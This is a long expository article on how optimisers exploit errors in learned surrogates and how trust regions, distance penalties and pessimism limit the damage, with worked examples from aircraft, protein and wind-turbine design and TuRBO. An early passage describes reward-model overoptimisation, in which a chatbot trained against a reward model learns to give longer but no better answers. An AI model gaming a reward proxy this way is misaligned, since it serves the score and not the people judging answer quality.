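# Trust regions and conservatism in optimisation against a learned surrogate

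## Why an optimiser finds the errors of a surrogate

Many problems in engineering, science and machine learning require finding the best of a large set of candidates when measuring the quality of even one is slow or expensive. The quantity to be improved is called the true objective. A surrogate is a model that predicts the true objective from past measurements and is quick to evaluate, so an optimiser searches the surrogate instead. A candidate can receive a high prediction because it is good or because the surrogate overestimates it, and an optimiser that uses only predictions treats the two cases alike. The second case is called surrogate exploitation.

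Aircraft design is a standard example. An engineer who wants a wing with low drag can simulate the airflow around any shape, but one simulation may take hours or days, and a thorough search would need thousands. So the engineer simulates a modest number of shapes, fits a smooth function that predicts drag from the shape parameters, and searches that function instead.

In protein design, the true objective might be how strongly a protein binds to a target, which a laboratory has to measure by making and testing each sequence. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of design from fixed datasets, describes the usual method. A neural network learns to predict the measured values by minimising its mean squared error on the recorded designs. The optimiser then starts from a known design and repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the network's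 prediction fastest.

For a chatbot, the true objective is the quality of its answers as a careful reader would judge them. The surrogate is a reward model, a network that predicts those judgements as a score, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical failure. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The reward model may then learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting for high scores will yield longer answers that are no better.

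### Selection among noisy predictions

A surrogate with a small average error can still mislead an optimiser, because the optimiser picks the candidate that the surrogate ranks highest, and an average over all candidates carries little information about that one. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove this in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* with a short construction. Half of the N candidates in a pool have true value 1 and the rest have true value 0. The surrogate is exact except at one candidate with true value 0, where it predicts 1 + b for some small positive b. Its R², the usual measure of how much of the variation a model accounts for, is 1 − 4(1 + b)²/N. With 1,000 candidates and b = 0.1, R² is 0.995, but the optimiser still picks a candidate whose true value is 0, because its predicted value is the highest.

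Their second construction keeps the mean squared error at 0.04 and changes only how the error is distributed across candidates. There are 100 candidates, one with a true value of 1 and the rest with 0. One surrogate is off by 0.2 at every candidate but still ranks the best one first. Another is exact except at one candidate with a true value of 0, for which it predicts 2, so it ranks that candidate first.

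Ma and Zhao built these cases by hand, and a real surrogate may not contain one extreme error, but ordinary noise is enough to make the chosen option worse than predicted. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option is expected to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased, that is, right on average.

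Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. By definition, the estimate for w is at least as high as the estimate for b, and the true value of w is at most that of b. So the over-prediction (estimate minus true value) at w is at least as large as at b. The over-prediction at b averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased and b does not depend on them. The average over-prediction at w is therefore zero or more, and it is strictly positive whenever noise can change which option has the highest estimate.

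In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, which Ben-Haim reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations. The average excess is 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten.

Real differences between the options shrink the effect, though less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, fixed an error in their simulation. When the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. When they lie two standard deviations apart, the decision maker picks the best option 92 per cent of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.21. An option is more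 likely to be chosen when its error is favourable, so the estimate is inflated on average even when the choice is correct.

Shared errors also reduce the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by h. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by h/2 on average. If the errors always coincide, the average error is zero. A smooth surrogate tends to make similar errors at neighbouring designs, so a thousand near-copies of one wing give the optimiser far fewer than a thousand independent chances to find an overestimate.

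Ma and Zhao bound how the effect grows with the number of candidates. They assume that the surrogate's errors have mean zero and are σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected over-prediction at the winner among N candidates is then at most 2σ√(ln N), or about 5.3σ for 1,000 candidates. A sharper version, σ√(2 ln(N + 1)), gives about 3.7σ. They also give examples with independent Gaussian errors and equally good candidates where the over-prediction is at least (1 − 1/e)σ times the normal quantile at 1 − 1/N, or about 2.0σ for 1,000 candidates. The upper bound holds for any pattern of dependence between errors, but the lower bound does not, for the reason just given about shared errors.

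The looser upper bound grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it from 5.3σ to about 7.4σ. An inflated prediction also does not necessarily mean a bad choice. On the instances behind the lower bound, every candidate is equally good, so the optimiser loses only the accuracy of its forecast. If this kind of noise were the only problem, correcting the forecast would be enough. Smith and Winkler propose roughly that, using a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. Ben-Haim's practical objection is that somebody has to supply the probability distributions the adjustment needs.

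The slow growth depends on how common large errors are assumed to be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. If the errors are normally distributed, selecting on the measure does little damage. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and pushing the measure higher lowers the goal.

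### Errors outside the data

Selection noise arises even when the optimiser stays among candidates similar to the training data. A different kind of error appears when it leaves the dataset's support, which is the part of the design space that the examples cover. Measurements constrain the fitted surface within the support, but predictions outside it depend on how the model extrapolates. Nothing makes the errors there average out to zero, so the model can overestimate or underestimate throughout a whole region, and by any amount.

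*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, makes this distinction between two forms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selection picks up some noise along with quality. In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the candidate out of the range where the correlation held. The essay likens the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the regressional form easier to overcome, by Bayesian correction. Such a correction needs an estimate of how large the errors are. Held-out examples provide one inside the support, where they were drawn, but not far from it.

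More data of the same kind does not fix the problem either. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, measure a surrogate by how often it ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. They bound this error by the sum of four terms, which account for the ranking error on the training pairs, the flexibility of the model class, the finite sample size, and the mismatch between the training pairs and pairs that involve nearly optimal designs. A larger sample reduces the sampling term but does not reduce the mismatch. They identify this mismatch as the dominant source of error, and they describe a regime in which the best designs lie far from the data and no method restricted to that data can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation.

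An optimiser makes the mismatch worse as it moves. The recipe in Kim and colleagues' review takes another step wherever the predicted slope is positive, and a slope that the network learned inside the data may well continue beyond it. For example, suppose the optimiser moves a distance s from a known design in the direction that the surrogate favours. The true gain is 2s − s², but the surrogate predicts 2s. It has the right direction and initial slope but misses the curvature.

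| Distance moved, s | Predicted gain, 2s | True gain, 2s − s² | Over-prediction, s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 |

The best move is s = 1. A move of 0.25 is nearly as good as predicted but captures less than half of the available gain. At s = 2 the design is only as good as the original, although the prediction is twice its value at s = 1. At s = 3 the design is much worse than the original. Everything past s = 1 is over-optimisation, where the surrogate score still rises while the true objective falls. The example contains no random noise, so the Bayesian treatment of the optimiser's curse makes no correction, and a search that follows the prediction never stops.

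### A limit, a price or a pessimistic surrogate

One remedy is a hard limit on distance from a known design. The optimiser may rely on the surrogate only inside a trust region, the set of candidates within a radius r of that design. In the example, the optimiser maximises 2s subject to s ≤ r. The prediction always rises with s, so the optimiser goes to the edge of the region, where s = r.

A penalty on distance leaves every candidate available but subtracts from the score of each according to how far it moves. With a penalty of λs² for a move of size s, the optimiser maximises 2s − λs². The slope, 2 − 2λs, is zero at s = 1/λ. Setting λ to 4 therefore gives a move of 0.25, setting it to 1 gives the ideal move of 1, and setting it to 1/3 gives the harmful move of 3.

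Limiting the distance to r and charging a penalty of 1/r per unit of squared distance lead to the same design, so they are two forms of one constraint. The penalty rate is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best attainable prediction rises as the limit loosens. If R is the permitted squared distance, the best prediction is 2√R, which rises at a rate of 1/√R, or 1/r.

One half of the equivalence holds very generally. Suppose a design maximises the prediction minus λ times the distance, for some positive λ. No design at the same distance or nearer can have a higher prediction, because it would also have a higher penalised score. The first design therefore also solves the problem with a hard limit set at its own distance. The other half, that a given limit has a matching penalty, does not always hold. It holds if the surrogate is concave (its slope never increases),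 the measure of distance is convex, and some candidate lies strictly inside the limit.

Without those conditions, a limit on distance and a penalty on distance can give different results. If the surrogate predicted a gain of s³, a limit of 1 would still hold the move at 1, but no penalty on squared distance would, because s³ − λs² grows without bound for any λ. Even in a well-behaved problem, a penalty may not determine a single move. If the penalty in the running example is λs instead of λs², the optimiser moves arbitrarily far when λ is below 2 and stays at the start when λ is above 2. When λ is exactly 2, every distance scores the same.

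Even when a distance limit and a distance penalty are equivalent, the penalty coefficient that matches a given radius depends on the surrogate. If the predicted slope were 4 instead of 2, a limit of 1 would still produce a move of 1, but a coefficient of 1 would produce a move of 2. Designers of reinforcement learning methods, which train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from rewards, ran into this difficulty. They measure distance by the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of two policies' probabilities. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) derives a penalty coefficient from theory, finds that it would make the steps very small, and imposes a limit instead. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) adds that a single coefficient rarely suits different problems, or even the whole of one training run. *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization* (2023)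 uses the equivalence directly by raising the coefficient when the divergence exceeds a chosen limit and lowering it when the divergence is below that limit.

Conservatism, or pessimism, lowers the surrogate's predictions wherever they may be too high, and the optimiser then searches the lowered surrogate. Ideally, the lowered surrogate never exceeds the true objective and equals it at the starting design, so the true improvement is at least as large as any it predicts. The penalised surrogate 2s − λs² has this property exactly when λ is at least 1. With λ = 4, its maximum has a predicted gain of 0.25 and a true gain of 0.4375. With λ = 0.5, the predicted gain is 2 and the true gain is zero.

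A penalty on distance is thus one way to make a surrogate pessimistic. In the theory behind the reinforcement learning methods above, a suitable penalty turns the surrogate into a lower bound on the policy's true performance. A designer can instead lower the predictions where training examples are sparse, or where several models fitted to the same data disagree. This leaves predictions unchanged in regions that are distant but well measured.

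Caution can make an optimiser miss better candidates. An identity in Ma and Zhao's paper shows that the true value lost by choosing the candidate with the highest predicted value, instead of the truly best one, is at most the under-prediction at the best candidate plus the over-prediction at the chosen one. Lowering predictions reduces the over-prediction, but it adds to the under-prediction if it also lowers the prediction for the best candidate. With a penalty of 4, the optimiser in the example is perfectly safe but gives up 0.5625 of a possible gain of 1.

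Choosing the right radius or penalty in the example required knowing the true curve, which an optimiser does not. The surrogate's predictions alone don't show that stopping at s = 1 is better than stopping at s = 3. An engineer who can simulate the design at s = 3 will find a loss of 3 where the surrogate predicted a gain of 6, and can pull back. Trust-region methods automate this check by comparing actual with predicted improvement. A team that must choose proteins from a fixed dataset cannot make this comparison. This setting is called offline optimisation, and Kim and colleagues describe it as active learning with zero rounds of queries to the true objective. They note that a search that can make such queries often explores uncertain regions to learn about them, while an offline search avoids them. Fine-tuning a chatbot falls somewhere between the two, since the reward model scores every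 answer immediately but careful human judgements arrive slowly and in small numbers. The fields therefore differ in whether the optimiser can observe the true gain during the search. If it can't, somebody has to set the amount of caution in advance.

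## Engineering trust regions: comparing predicted with actual improvement

When an engineer simulates a design that the surrogate recommended, a trust-region method uses the result to evaluate the surrogate as well as the design. The next search may go further if the design improved about as much as the surrogate predicted, but otherwise has to stay closer.

Numerical analysts developed this procedure for searches that replace a function with a quadratic approximation, which is accurate near the current point and unreliable further away. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) extended it to the approximations that engineers use, such as a simpler physical simulation or a fitted formula. Alexandrov and colleagues noted that earlier researchers in structural design had mostly studied whether a search would converge to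 the best design according to the approximation, and they wanted a guarantee about the original problem instead.

Engineers call the slow, accurate simulation high-fidelity and the quick one low-fidelity. A multi-fidelity method combines the two, with the high-fidelity simulation supplying the true objective. But Alexandrov points out in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO* that every computational model is an approximation, and a trust region does not protect against errors in the high-fidelity simulation.

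### The ratio test and the update rule

Each iteration starts from a current design x and a radius δ.

1. Run the high-fidelity simulation at x to get the true value and the gradient, which is the slope with respect to each design variable. Build a surrogate that has the same value and gradient at x.
2. Search the surrogate for the best design within distance δ of x. Call the recommended change s.
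3. Run the high-fidelity simulation at x + s.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement.
5. Move to x + s if it is better than x, and otherwise stay at x. Resize the region and repeat.

For a quantity that should be small, such as drag, let f be the true objective and a the surrogate. The ratio is then

r = (f(x) − f(x + s)) / (f(x) − a(x + s)).

A ratio of 1 means the design improved exactly as predicted, 0 means it did not improve, and a negative ratio means it got worse. Alexandrov and colleagues give 0.10 and 0.75 as typical thresholds for resizing the trust region.

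| Ratio | New radius |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | c₁ times the length of the step just tried, with c₁ below 1 |
| From 0.10 to 0.75 | The length of the step just tried |
| Above 0.75 | c₂ times the current radius, with c₂ above 1, up to a fixed maximum |

After a failed step, the method calculates the new, smaller radius from the length of that step rather than from the old radius. Suppose the radius is 4, and the design the surrogate rates highest is 1 away from the centre but turns out to be bad. Halving the radius to 2 would leave that design inside the region, and the search could pick it again. Halving the step length gives a radius of 0.5, which excludes it.

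Accepting a design is a separate decision from trusting the surrogate. With a ratio of 0.05, the search moves to the new design because it is slightly better, but shrinks the region because the surrogate predicted twenty times as much improvement. The test is also one-sided, since the region still grows when a design improves by three times the predicted amount, even though the surrogate is plainly inaccurate. Such an error would matter to an engineer who needed to know the drag, but it does no harm if the aim is only to reduce it.

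The maximum radius limits how large the region can grow after repeated successes. It also limits where the theory's assumptions must hold, because the search may test designs up to that distance from any design it has accepted. Alexandrov's later version adds a minimum radius.

Before trust regions, engineers restricted the size of design changes with move limits, which they set and adjusted by judgement. This often worked, but Alexandrov and colleagues knew of no convergence proof for an algorithm that used move limits. A trust radius also restricts the size of changes, but a fixed rule adjusts it using measured results.

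### Two starting radii in the running example

In the running example, the true gain is 2s − s² and the surrogate predicts 2s, so the ratio for a first step of length s is 1 − s/2. After moving to a new position p, the engineer builds a new straight-line surrogate with the correct slope there, 2 − 2p. The table uses the thresholds above, and the radius halves after a failure and doubles after a good prediction.

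| First radius | Position tried | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Rejected; radius falls to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Accepted |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.875 | Accepted; radius grows to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Accepted; radius stays at 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Rejected; radius falls to 0.25 |
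| 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | Accepted |

Both searches end at the best design, s = 1, where the slope is zero and the surrogate predicts no gain from any further change. Starting with the smaller radius takes two more simulations than starting with the larger one. A fixed radius of 2 would have failed, because the search would have proposed the same useless design every time.

Whether the search lands exactly on 1 depends on the numbers chosen. From a first radius of 3, it rejects the design at 3 and accepts the one at 1.5. It then crosses back and forth over the optimum, accepting 0.75, 1.125 and 0.9375, so its distance from the optimum halves each time. Between these steps it proposes 0, 1.5 and 0.75 again and rejects them, but an engineer who stores past results doesn't need to rerun those simulations. With a surrogate that had the correct curvature, the search would have reached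 1 on its first trial.

### Why the surrogate must match the true slope

Shrinking the region helps only if the surrogate becomes more reliable close to the current design. This is guaranteed when the surrogate matches the true objective's value and gradient there, a condition called first-order consistency. When the step is small, halving it roughly halves the predicted improvement and quarters the surrogate's error, so the ratio of actual to predicted improvement approaches 1 as the step shrinks. In the running example, the error is s² and the prediction is 2s, so a small enough step always passes the test, as long as the slope is not already zero.

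If the surrogate's slope at the current design doesn't match the true slope, the search can keep shrinking the trust region without ever finding a step it accepts. Suppose the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign, so it recommends moving in the negative direction. For a step of length t it predicts a gain of 2t, but the actual gain is −2t − t². The ratio of actual to predicted gain is −1 − t/2, which is below −1 however small the step. The search therefore rejects every trial and the radius falls towards zero, even though a better design lies in the positive direction.

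A mismatch in value is also harmful. If the surrogate has the right slope but overestimates the gain everywhere by 0.5, it predicts an improvement of 2s + 0.5. At a step of 0.01, the ratio of actual to predicted improvement is about 0.04, and it keeps falling as the step shrinks.

The gradient does not have to be exact, however. If the surrogate's slope were 4 where the true slope is 2, the ratio for small steps would approach 0.5, and the search would still make progress. March and Willcox's *Provably Convergent Multifidelity Optimization Algorithm Not Requiring High-Fidelity Derivatives* summarises one version of the convergence theory, which requires only that the gradient error stay below a constant times the true gradient.

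A low-fidelity simulation rarely matches the high-fidelity one, so the engineer corrects it, for example by multiplying its output by a scale factor. This factor is based on the ratio of the high-fidelity value to the low-fidelity value at the current design, and on how fast that ratio changes there. Suppose the high-fidelity drag is 10 and falls by 2 per unit of design change, while the low-fidelity drag is 8 and rises by 1. The scale factor is then 1.25 at the current design and falls by about 0.406 per unit. After a small change t, the corrected prediction is (1.25 − 0.406t)(8 + t), or approximately 10 − 2t. This matches the high-fidelity value and slope at the current design, even though the uncorrected simulation predicted that drag would rise.

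An additive correction instead adds a linear function, here 2 − 3t, to make up the difference, and the corrected prediction is again 10 − 2t. Neither correction guarantees an accurate prediction far from the current design, where accuracy depends on how well the low-fidelity simulation captures the curvature of the true objective.

The matching slopes also explain why, after a failed step, the search starts again inside a smaller region so that the direction can change. Shortening the failed step, as a line search does, would be simpler but would keep its direction. Suppose an optimiser working on the surrogate goes from A to B, then turns and ends at C. The true objective improves at the start of the path from A to B because the slopes match at A. It need not improve along the straight line from A to C, so a shorter step along that line may fail at every length.

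### What the convergence proof promises

Alexandrov and colleagues derive their guarantee from a theorem Powell proved for classical trust regions in 1975. The true objective must be smooth and must not improve without limit, and the curvature of the surrogates must stay bounded. The improvement the surrogate predicts for each step must also be at least a fixed fraction of what a straight-line model would predict for a move directly downhill within the region. The search of the surrogate in step 2 can therefore be approximate.

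Under these conditions, the gradient of the true objective comes arbitrarily close to zero as the search continues. With a slightly stricter rule for accepting steps, the gradient converges to zero rather than only approaching it from time to time. Global convergence here means that the result holds from any starting design, but it does not guarantee that the search finds the best design overall.

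A design with zero gradient is a stationary point. It may be a local optimum, which is better than everything nearby, or a saddle point, which is best in some directions and worst in others. If the running example had a second, higher peak at s = 10, both searches in the table would still stop at s = 1. Because the example has only one peak, the first radius affected only how much work the searches took. When there are several peaks, the first radius can also affect which one the search reaches.

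The test is harder to apply when a design must also satisfy constraints. A wing has to be strong enough as well as efficient, and a surrogate that safely overestimates drag may still be wrong about strength. Alexandrov's extension builds matching surrogates for the constraints as well as the objective, then computes the ratio from a combined score, which is the objective plus a penalty for violating the constraints. The penalty coefficient rises only as far as needed to keep the predicted improvement in this score positive.

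### Surrogates built without gradients

Many simulations do not supply a gradient, and a laboratory experiment never does. March and Willcox rely on a weaker condition, in which the surrogate's errors need not vanish at any radius but must shrink with it. They call a surrogate m fully linear on a region of radius Δ if, everywhere in the region,

|f − m| ≤ κ_f Δ² and ‖∇f − ∇m‖ ≤ κ_g Δ,

where ∇ denotes the gradient, and the constants κ_f and κ_g do not depend on the radius or the location. The surrogate's own slope must also change at a bounded rate. As the radius falls to zero, the surrogate's slope then approaches the true slope.

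In the running example, an engineer who cannot compute the slope could simulate the designs at 0 and Δ and draw a line through the results. The line has slope 2 − Δ instead of 2. Within Δ of the start, in either direction, its slope is wrong by at most 3Δ and its value by at most 2Δ². These lines are therefore fully linear, with κ_g = 3 and κ_f = 2.

A zero slope is now ambiguous. With Δ = 2, the two simulated designs have the same true gain, so the line between them is flat. A search that stopped whenever its surrogate was flat would stop at the original design. The criticality step prevents this by shrinking the region when the surrogate looks flat, building a new surrogate and checking again. March and Willcox reduce the radius by a tenth each time, which in the example gives a radius of 1.8 and a slope of 0.2, enough to restart the search. The algorithm stops only if the surrogate remains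 flat down to a very small radius.

With n design variables, a fully linear surrogate needs at least n + 1 simulated designs, and their positions matter. With two variables, for example, designs that all lie on one line give no information about the slope across it. March and Willcox's algorithm reuses earlier simulations where they are well placed and runs new ones where they are not. For an airfoil with 11 variables, it may need up to 11 extra simulations before it can propose a step.

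Their surrogate is the low-fidelity simulation plus an estimate of its error. The error is known exactly at designs where the engineer has run both the low- and high-fidelity simulations. The algorithm fits a smooth function through these errors, using a linear part plus a set of bumps centred on the simulated designs. In their tests, it uses results from up to ten trust-region radii away. Distant results improve the surrogate's overall shape, even though the next step has to stay inside the region. The value-and-gradient corrections described above discard such results and are rebuilt at each new design.

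March and Willcox also simplify the update rule, doubling the radius if the ratio is at least 0.2 and halving it otherwise. In the running example, this rule takes five trials instead of four from a first radius of 0.25, because it doubles the radius one time too many. They tested their settings on the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-variable problem, and averaged the results from at least ten random starts for each setting. Any threshold from 0 to 0.2 performed well, but the number of high-fidelity evaluations rose substantially when the factors differed from 2 and 0.5. They recommend repeating the tests on other problems.

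### Noise in the ratio

The ratio test relies on the difference between two simulated values being a real difference in quality. Suppose each simulated value in the running example can be wrong by up to 0.05, so the measured improvement can be wrong by up to 0.1. For a first step of length 1, the predicted improvement is 2, so the ratio is off by at most 0.05. For a step of length 0.05, the predicted improvement is only 0.1, so the ratio can be off by as much as 1, and a nearly perfect prediction can look like a complete failure. The search then shrinks the region, which makes the next ratio noisier.

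Noise also biases the comparison. The search keeps a design because its simulated value was good, so that value is probably better than the design's true value (the optimizer's curse). Later designs then have to beat this overly optimistic value. Simulating the current design again, and using only the new result, removes this bias.

If the noise is random, the engineer can average n independent runs of each simulation, which divides the typical error by √n. Far from the optimum, halving the step roughly halves the predicted improvement, so the engineer needs four times as many runs to keep the ratio equally reliable. Near the optimum, the slope also falls. In the example, a step of length d taken at a distance d from the optimum has a predicted improvement of 2d² and an actual improvement of d². Halving d divides both by four, so an equally reliable ratio takes sixteen times as many runs.

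Adaptive-sampling trust-region methods therefore choose the number of repeats as they go, using few when the radius is large and many when it is small. Simulating both designs under the same random conditions, such as the same sequence of gusts, can also help, because any error the two runs share cancels in the difference.

Repeating a simulation at the same design does not help when the error is the same each time. March and Willcox had this problem with Cart3D, a program that computes the airflow around a shape on an automatically refined mesh. The convergence proof requires drag to be a smooth function of the shape, but Cart3D calculates drag only to within a tolerance, so the computed values do not vary smoothly. In their tests the surrogate's gradient never reached zero. The search stalled and the trust region's radius collapsed, which they used as a signal to stop. A collapsed radius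 is weaker evidence of an optimum than a zero gradient, because a surrogate with the wrong slope can make the radius collapse at a poor design.

### How many expensive simulations the method saves

In *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization* (2000), Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues at NASA tested the first-order method on a problem they expected to be difficult for it. They reduced the drag of a wing section with a flap by changing its angle to the airflow and the flap's vertical position. Their high-fidelity simulation included the viscosity of air and took about 21 minutes. The low-fidelity one left viscosity out and took about 23 seconds, but changes that lowered the drag in one simulation tended to raise it in the other.

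A standard optimiser that used only the high-fidelity simulation needed 14 runs and 13 gradient calculations, which took about 12 hours of computing. The trust-region method needed three of each and took about 2.4 hours. The multiplicative correction at the starting design reversed the low-fidelity trend, and the next design was the optimum. In earlier tests on a wing and an airfoil, where the low-fidelity model solved the same equations on a coarser mesh, the saving was about threefold.

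The fivefold result comes from a problem with two variables, and the researchers wanted tests on larger problems. It also depended on a program that could calculate each gradient directly, with as much computation as one or two ordinary runs. When March and Willcox had to estimate gradients from extra simulations on the Rosenbrock function, the first-order methods lost their advantage. With imperfect low-fidelity models, these methods needed between 171 and 503 high-fidelity evaluations on average, and one combination failed. A quasi-Newton method, a conventional optimiser that uses no low-fidelity model, needed 69.

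March and Willcox's method needed between 5 and 7 evaluations on the same function when the low-fidelity model was perfect. With a model whose trends were mostly backwards, it needed 100 to 250, depending on the width of the bumps in the error estimate. With a model that was zero everywhere, and so uninformative, it needed 107 to 223, which means the misleading model was about as useful as none. The algorithm still reached the optimum, but it needed more evaluations than the conventional optimiser.

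March and Willcox tested a supersonic airfoil with 11 variables and found that the result depended on the type of correction. They wanted a lift coefficient of 0.3 with limited drag, so the score to be minimised included the squared difference between the lift coefficient and 0.3. They tried one low-fidelity model with the same target and another with a target of 0.4. The table gives the average number of high-fidelity evaluations.

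| Method | Low-fidelity target 0.3 | Low-fidelity target 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Newton, high-fidelity only | 643 | 643 |
| Interpolated error | 54 to 78 | 147 to 152 |
| Additive first-order correction | 80 | 83 |
| Multiplicative first-order correction | 123 | 642 |

The wrong target eliminated the saving from the multiplicative correction but hardly affected the saving from the additive one. A likely reason is that (L − 0.3)² and (L − 0.4)² differ by 0.2L − 0.07, where L is the lift. If lift changes almost linearly with the design, an additive linear correction removes nearly all of the error. A multiplicative correction divides by the low-fidelity score, which approaches zero at designs that are good only for the wrong target. The saving thus depends on whether the correction can represent the error, so even a badly wrong low-fidelity model can be useful.

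Adding another low-fidelity model can also help. March and Willcox combined several corrected models, giving each more weight where its estimated error was smaller. In one airfoil test, a third model that got many trends wrong still reduced the number of high-fidelity evaluations from 126 to 84. Both lower-fidelity models had to run about 30,000 times in that test, which is worthwhile only if each run takes almost no compute.

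Jasa, Bortolotti and colleagues (2022), in *Effectively using multifidelity optimization for wind turbine design*, adapted March and Willcox's algorithm to three wind-energy problems and reported that it needed 38 to 58 per cent of the computation required by high-fidelity optimisation. They gave up the convergence guarantee to use a more flexible error model, because they considered a design close to the optimum good enough in practice.

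Their turbine blade is also a clear case of surrogate exploitation. They adjusted the blade's width and twist to maximise power at one wind speed. The low-fidelity simulation assumed steady conditions, and the high-fidelity one included turbulence. Optimising the low-fidelity simulation alone produced a narrower, less twisted blade that operated close to stall, the point at which the airflow separates and the blade loses lift. Of the three optimised blades, this one had the highest power in the low-fidelity simulation and the lowest in the high-fidelity one, because turbulence kept pushing it into stall. The trust-region search made the blade wider and more twisted instead. This blade's power was within 0.2 per cent of that from high-fidelity optimisation, and the search used 63 high-fidelity runs instead of 1,511.

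The trust-region method might compare less favourably with a different conventional optimiser. The one used here estimated gradients from small differences between turbulent simulations, and Jasa and colleagues attribute its high count of 1,511 runs to the noise in those gradients. Across their cases, the trust-region method needed between 38 and 58 per cent of the computation that high-fidelity optimisation did. The lowest figure was for a problem with one design variable, a setting in the controller that adjusts the angle of the blades. The highest was for the placement of seven turbines, which had 14 variables and many local optima. The layout it found would produce about 0.5 per cent less energy per year than the one from high-fidelity optimisation, so part of the saving in computation came from accepting a slightly worse design.

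The difference in computation between the simulations also limits the saving. In the layout problem, one high-fidelity run took as much computation as about 34 low-fidelity runs, so a method that needed more than about 34 extra low-fidelity runs for each high-fidelity run it avoided would have increased the total computation. Jasa and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of turbine blades in which a first-order trust-region method converged more slowly than high-fidelity optimisation alone.

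All of these methods search outwards from one design at a time, which can be inefficient when the whole design space is small enough to explore. March and Willcox also tested efficient global optimisation, which fits a probabilistic surrogate to every result so far and looks for promising designs anywhere in the space. It needed only 27 or 28 evaluations on the two-variable Rosenbrock function with imperfect low-fidelity models, far fewer than their trust-region method. But it failed to come within 20 per cent of the lowest drag for the supersonic airfoil, even after 1,500 evaluations.

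## Bayesian optimisation: resizing a region by counting successes and failures

Efficient global optimisation, which failed on March and Willcox's 11-variable airfoil, is a form of Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian methods refit a probabilistic surrogate after each round of measurements. They work well with a handful of design variables but have long struggled with dozens or hundreds. One remedy, used by the popular method TuRBO, is to confine the search to a trust region. TuRBO resizes the region based only on how often the search improves on its best design, without using the ratio test.

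### Gaussian processes and length scales

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Once fitted, it gives a normal distribution for the true value of any unmeasured design, with the mean as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. A formula called a kernel sets how strongly the values at two designs correlate. With the squared-exponential kernel, the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. This is 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. The prediction returns to the overall average at designs more than three length scales from every measured design. Most implementations fit a separate length scale for each variable, and a variable with little influence gets a long one.

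An acquisition function turns these distributions into a choice of design. Expected improvement scores a design by how much it would beat the best one so far on average, counting a shortfall as zero. Thompson sampling draws a random function from the Gaussian process and picks the design that is best under that function. Both can favour a design for the uncertainty in its value, because the search will measure it next.

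Having many variables makes modelling difficult because designs lie farther apart. If every variable runs from 0 to 1, the distance between two random designs is roughly √(D/6), where D is the number of variables, which gives 1 for 6 variables and 3.2 for 60. With a length scale of 0.5, the correlation between the two designs falls from 0.14 to about two in a billion. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) calculated in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* that with this length scale and 24 variables, even 5,000 evenly spread designs are almost uncorrelated. Such a surrogate provides almost no information about unmeasured designs.

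### How TuRBO moves and resizes its box

*Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) introduced TuRBO and gave two reasons for searching locally. The true objective may change quickly in one part of the space and slowly in another, while an ordinary Gaussian process uses the same length scales everywhere. Also, most of a large space remains uncertain, so a global search keeps exploring it instead of refining good designs.

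The version with a single region works as follows.

1. Measure some designs spread across the whole space and fit a Gaussian process to them.
2. Centre a box on the best design, with a base side L of 0.8.
3. Choose a batch of q designs inside the box by Thompson sampling, and measure them.
4. Count a success if at least one of them beats the best design so far, and otherwise a failure. Move the centre to the new best design.
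5. After three successes in a row, double L, up to a maximum of 1.6. After a long enough run of failures, halve it. Either change resets both counts.
6. If L falls below 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008, abandon the region and start again with new designs. Otherwise refit the surrogate and return to step 3.

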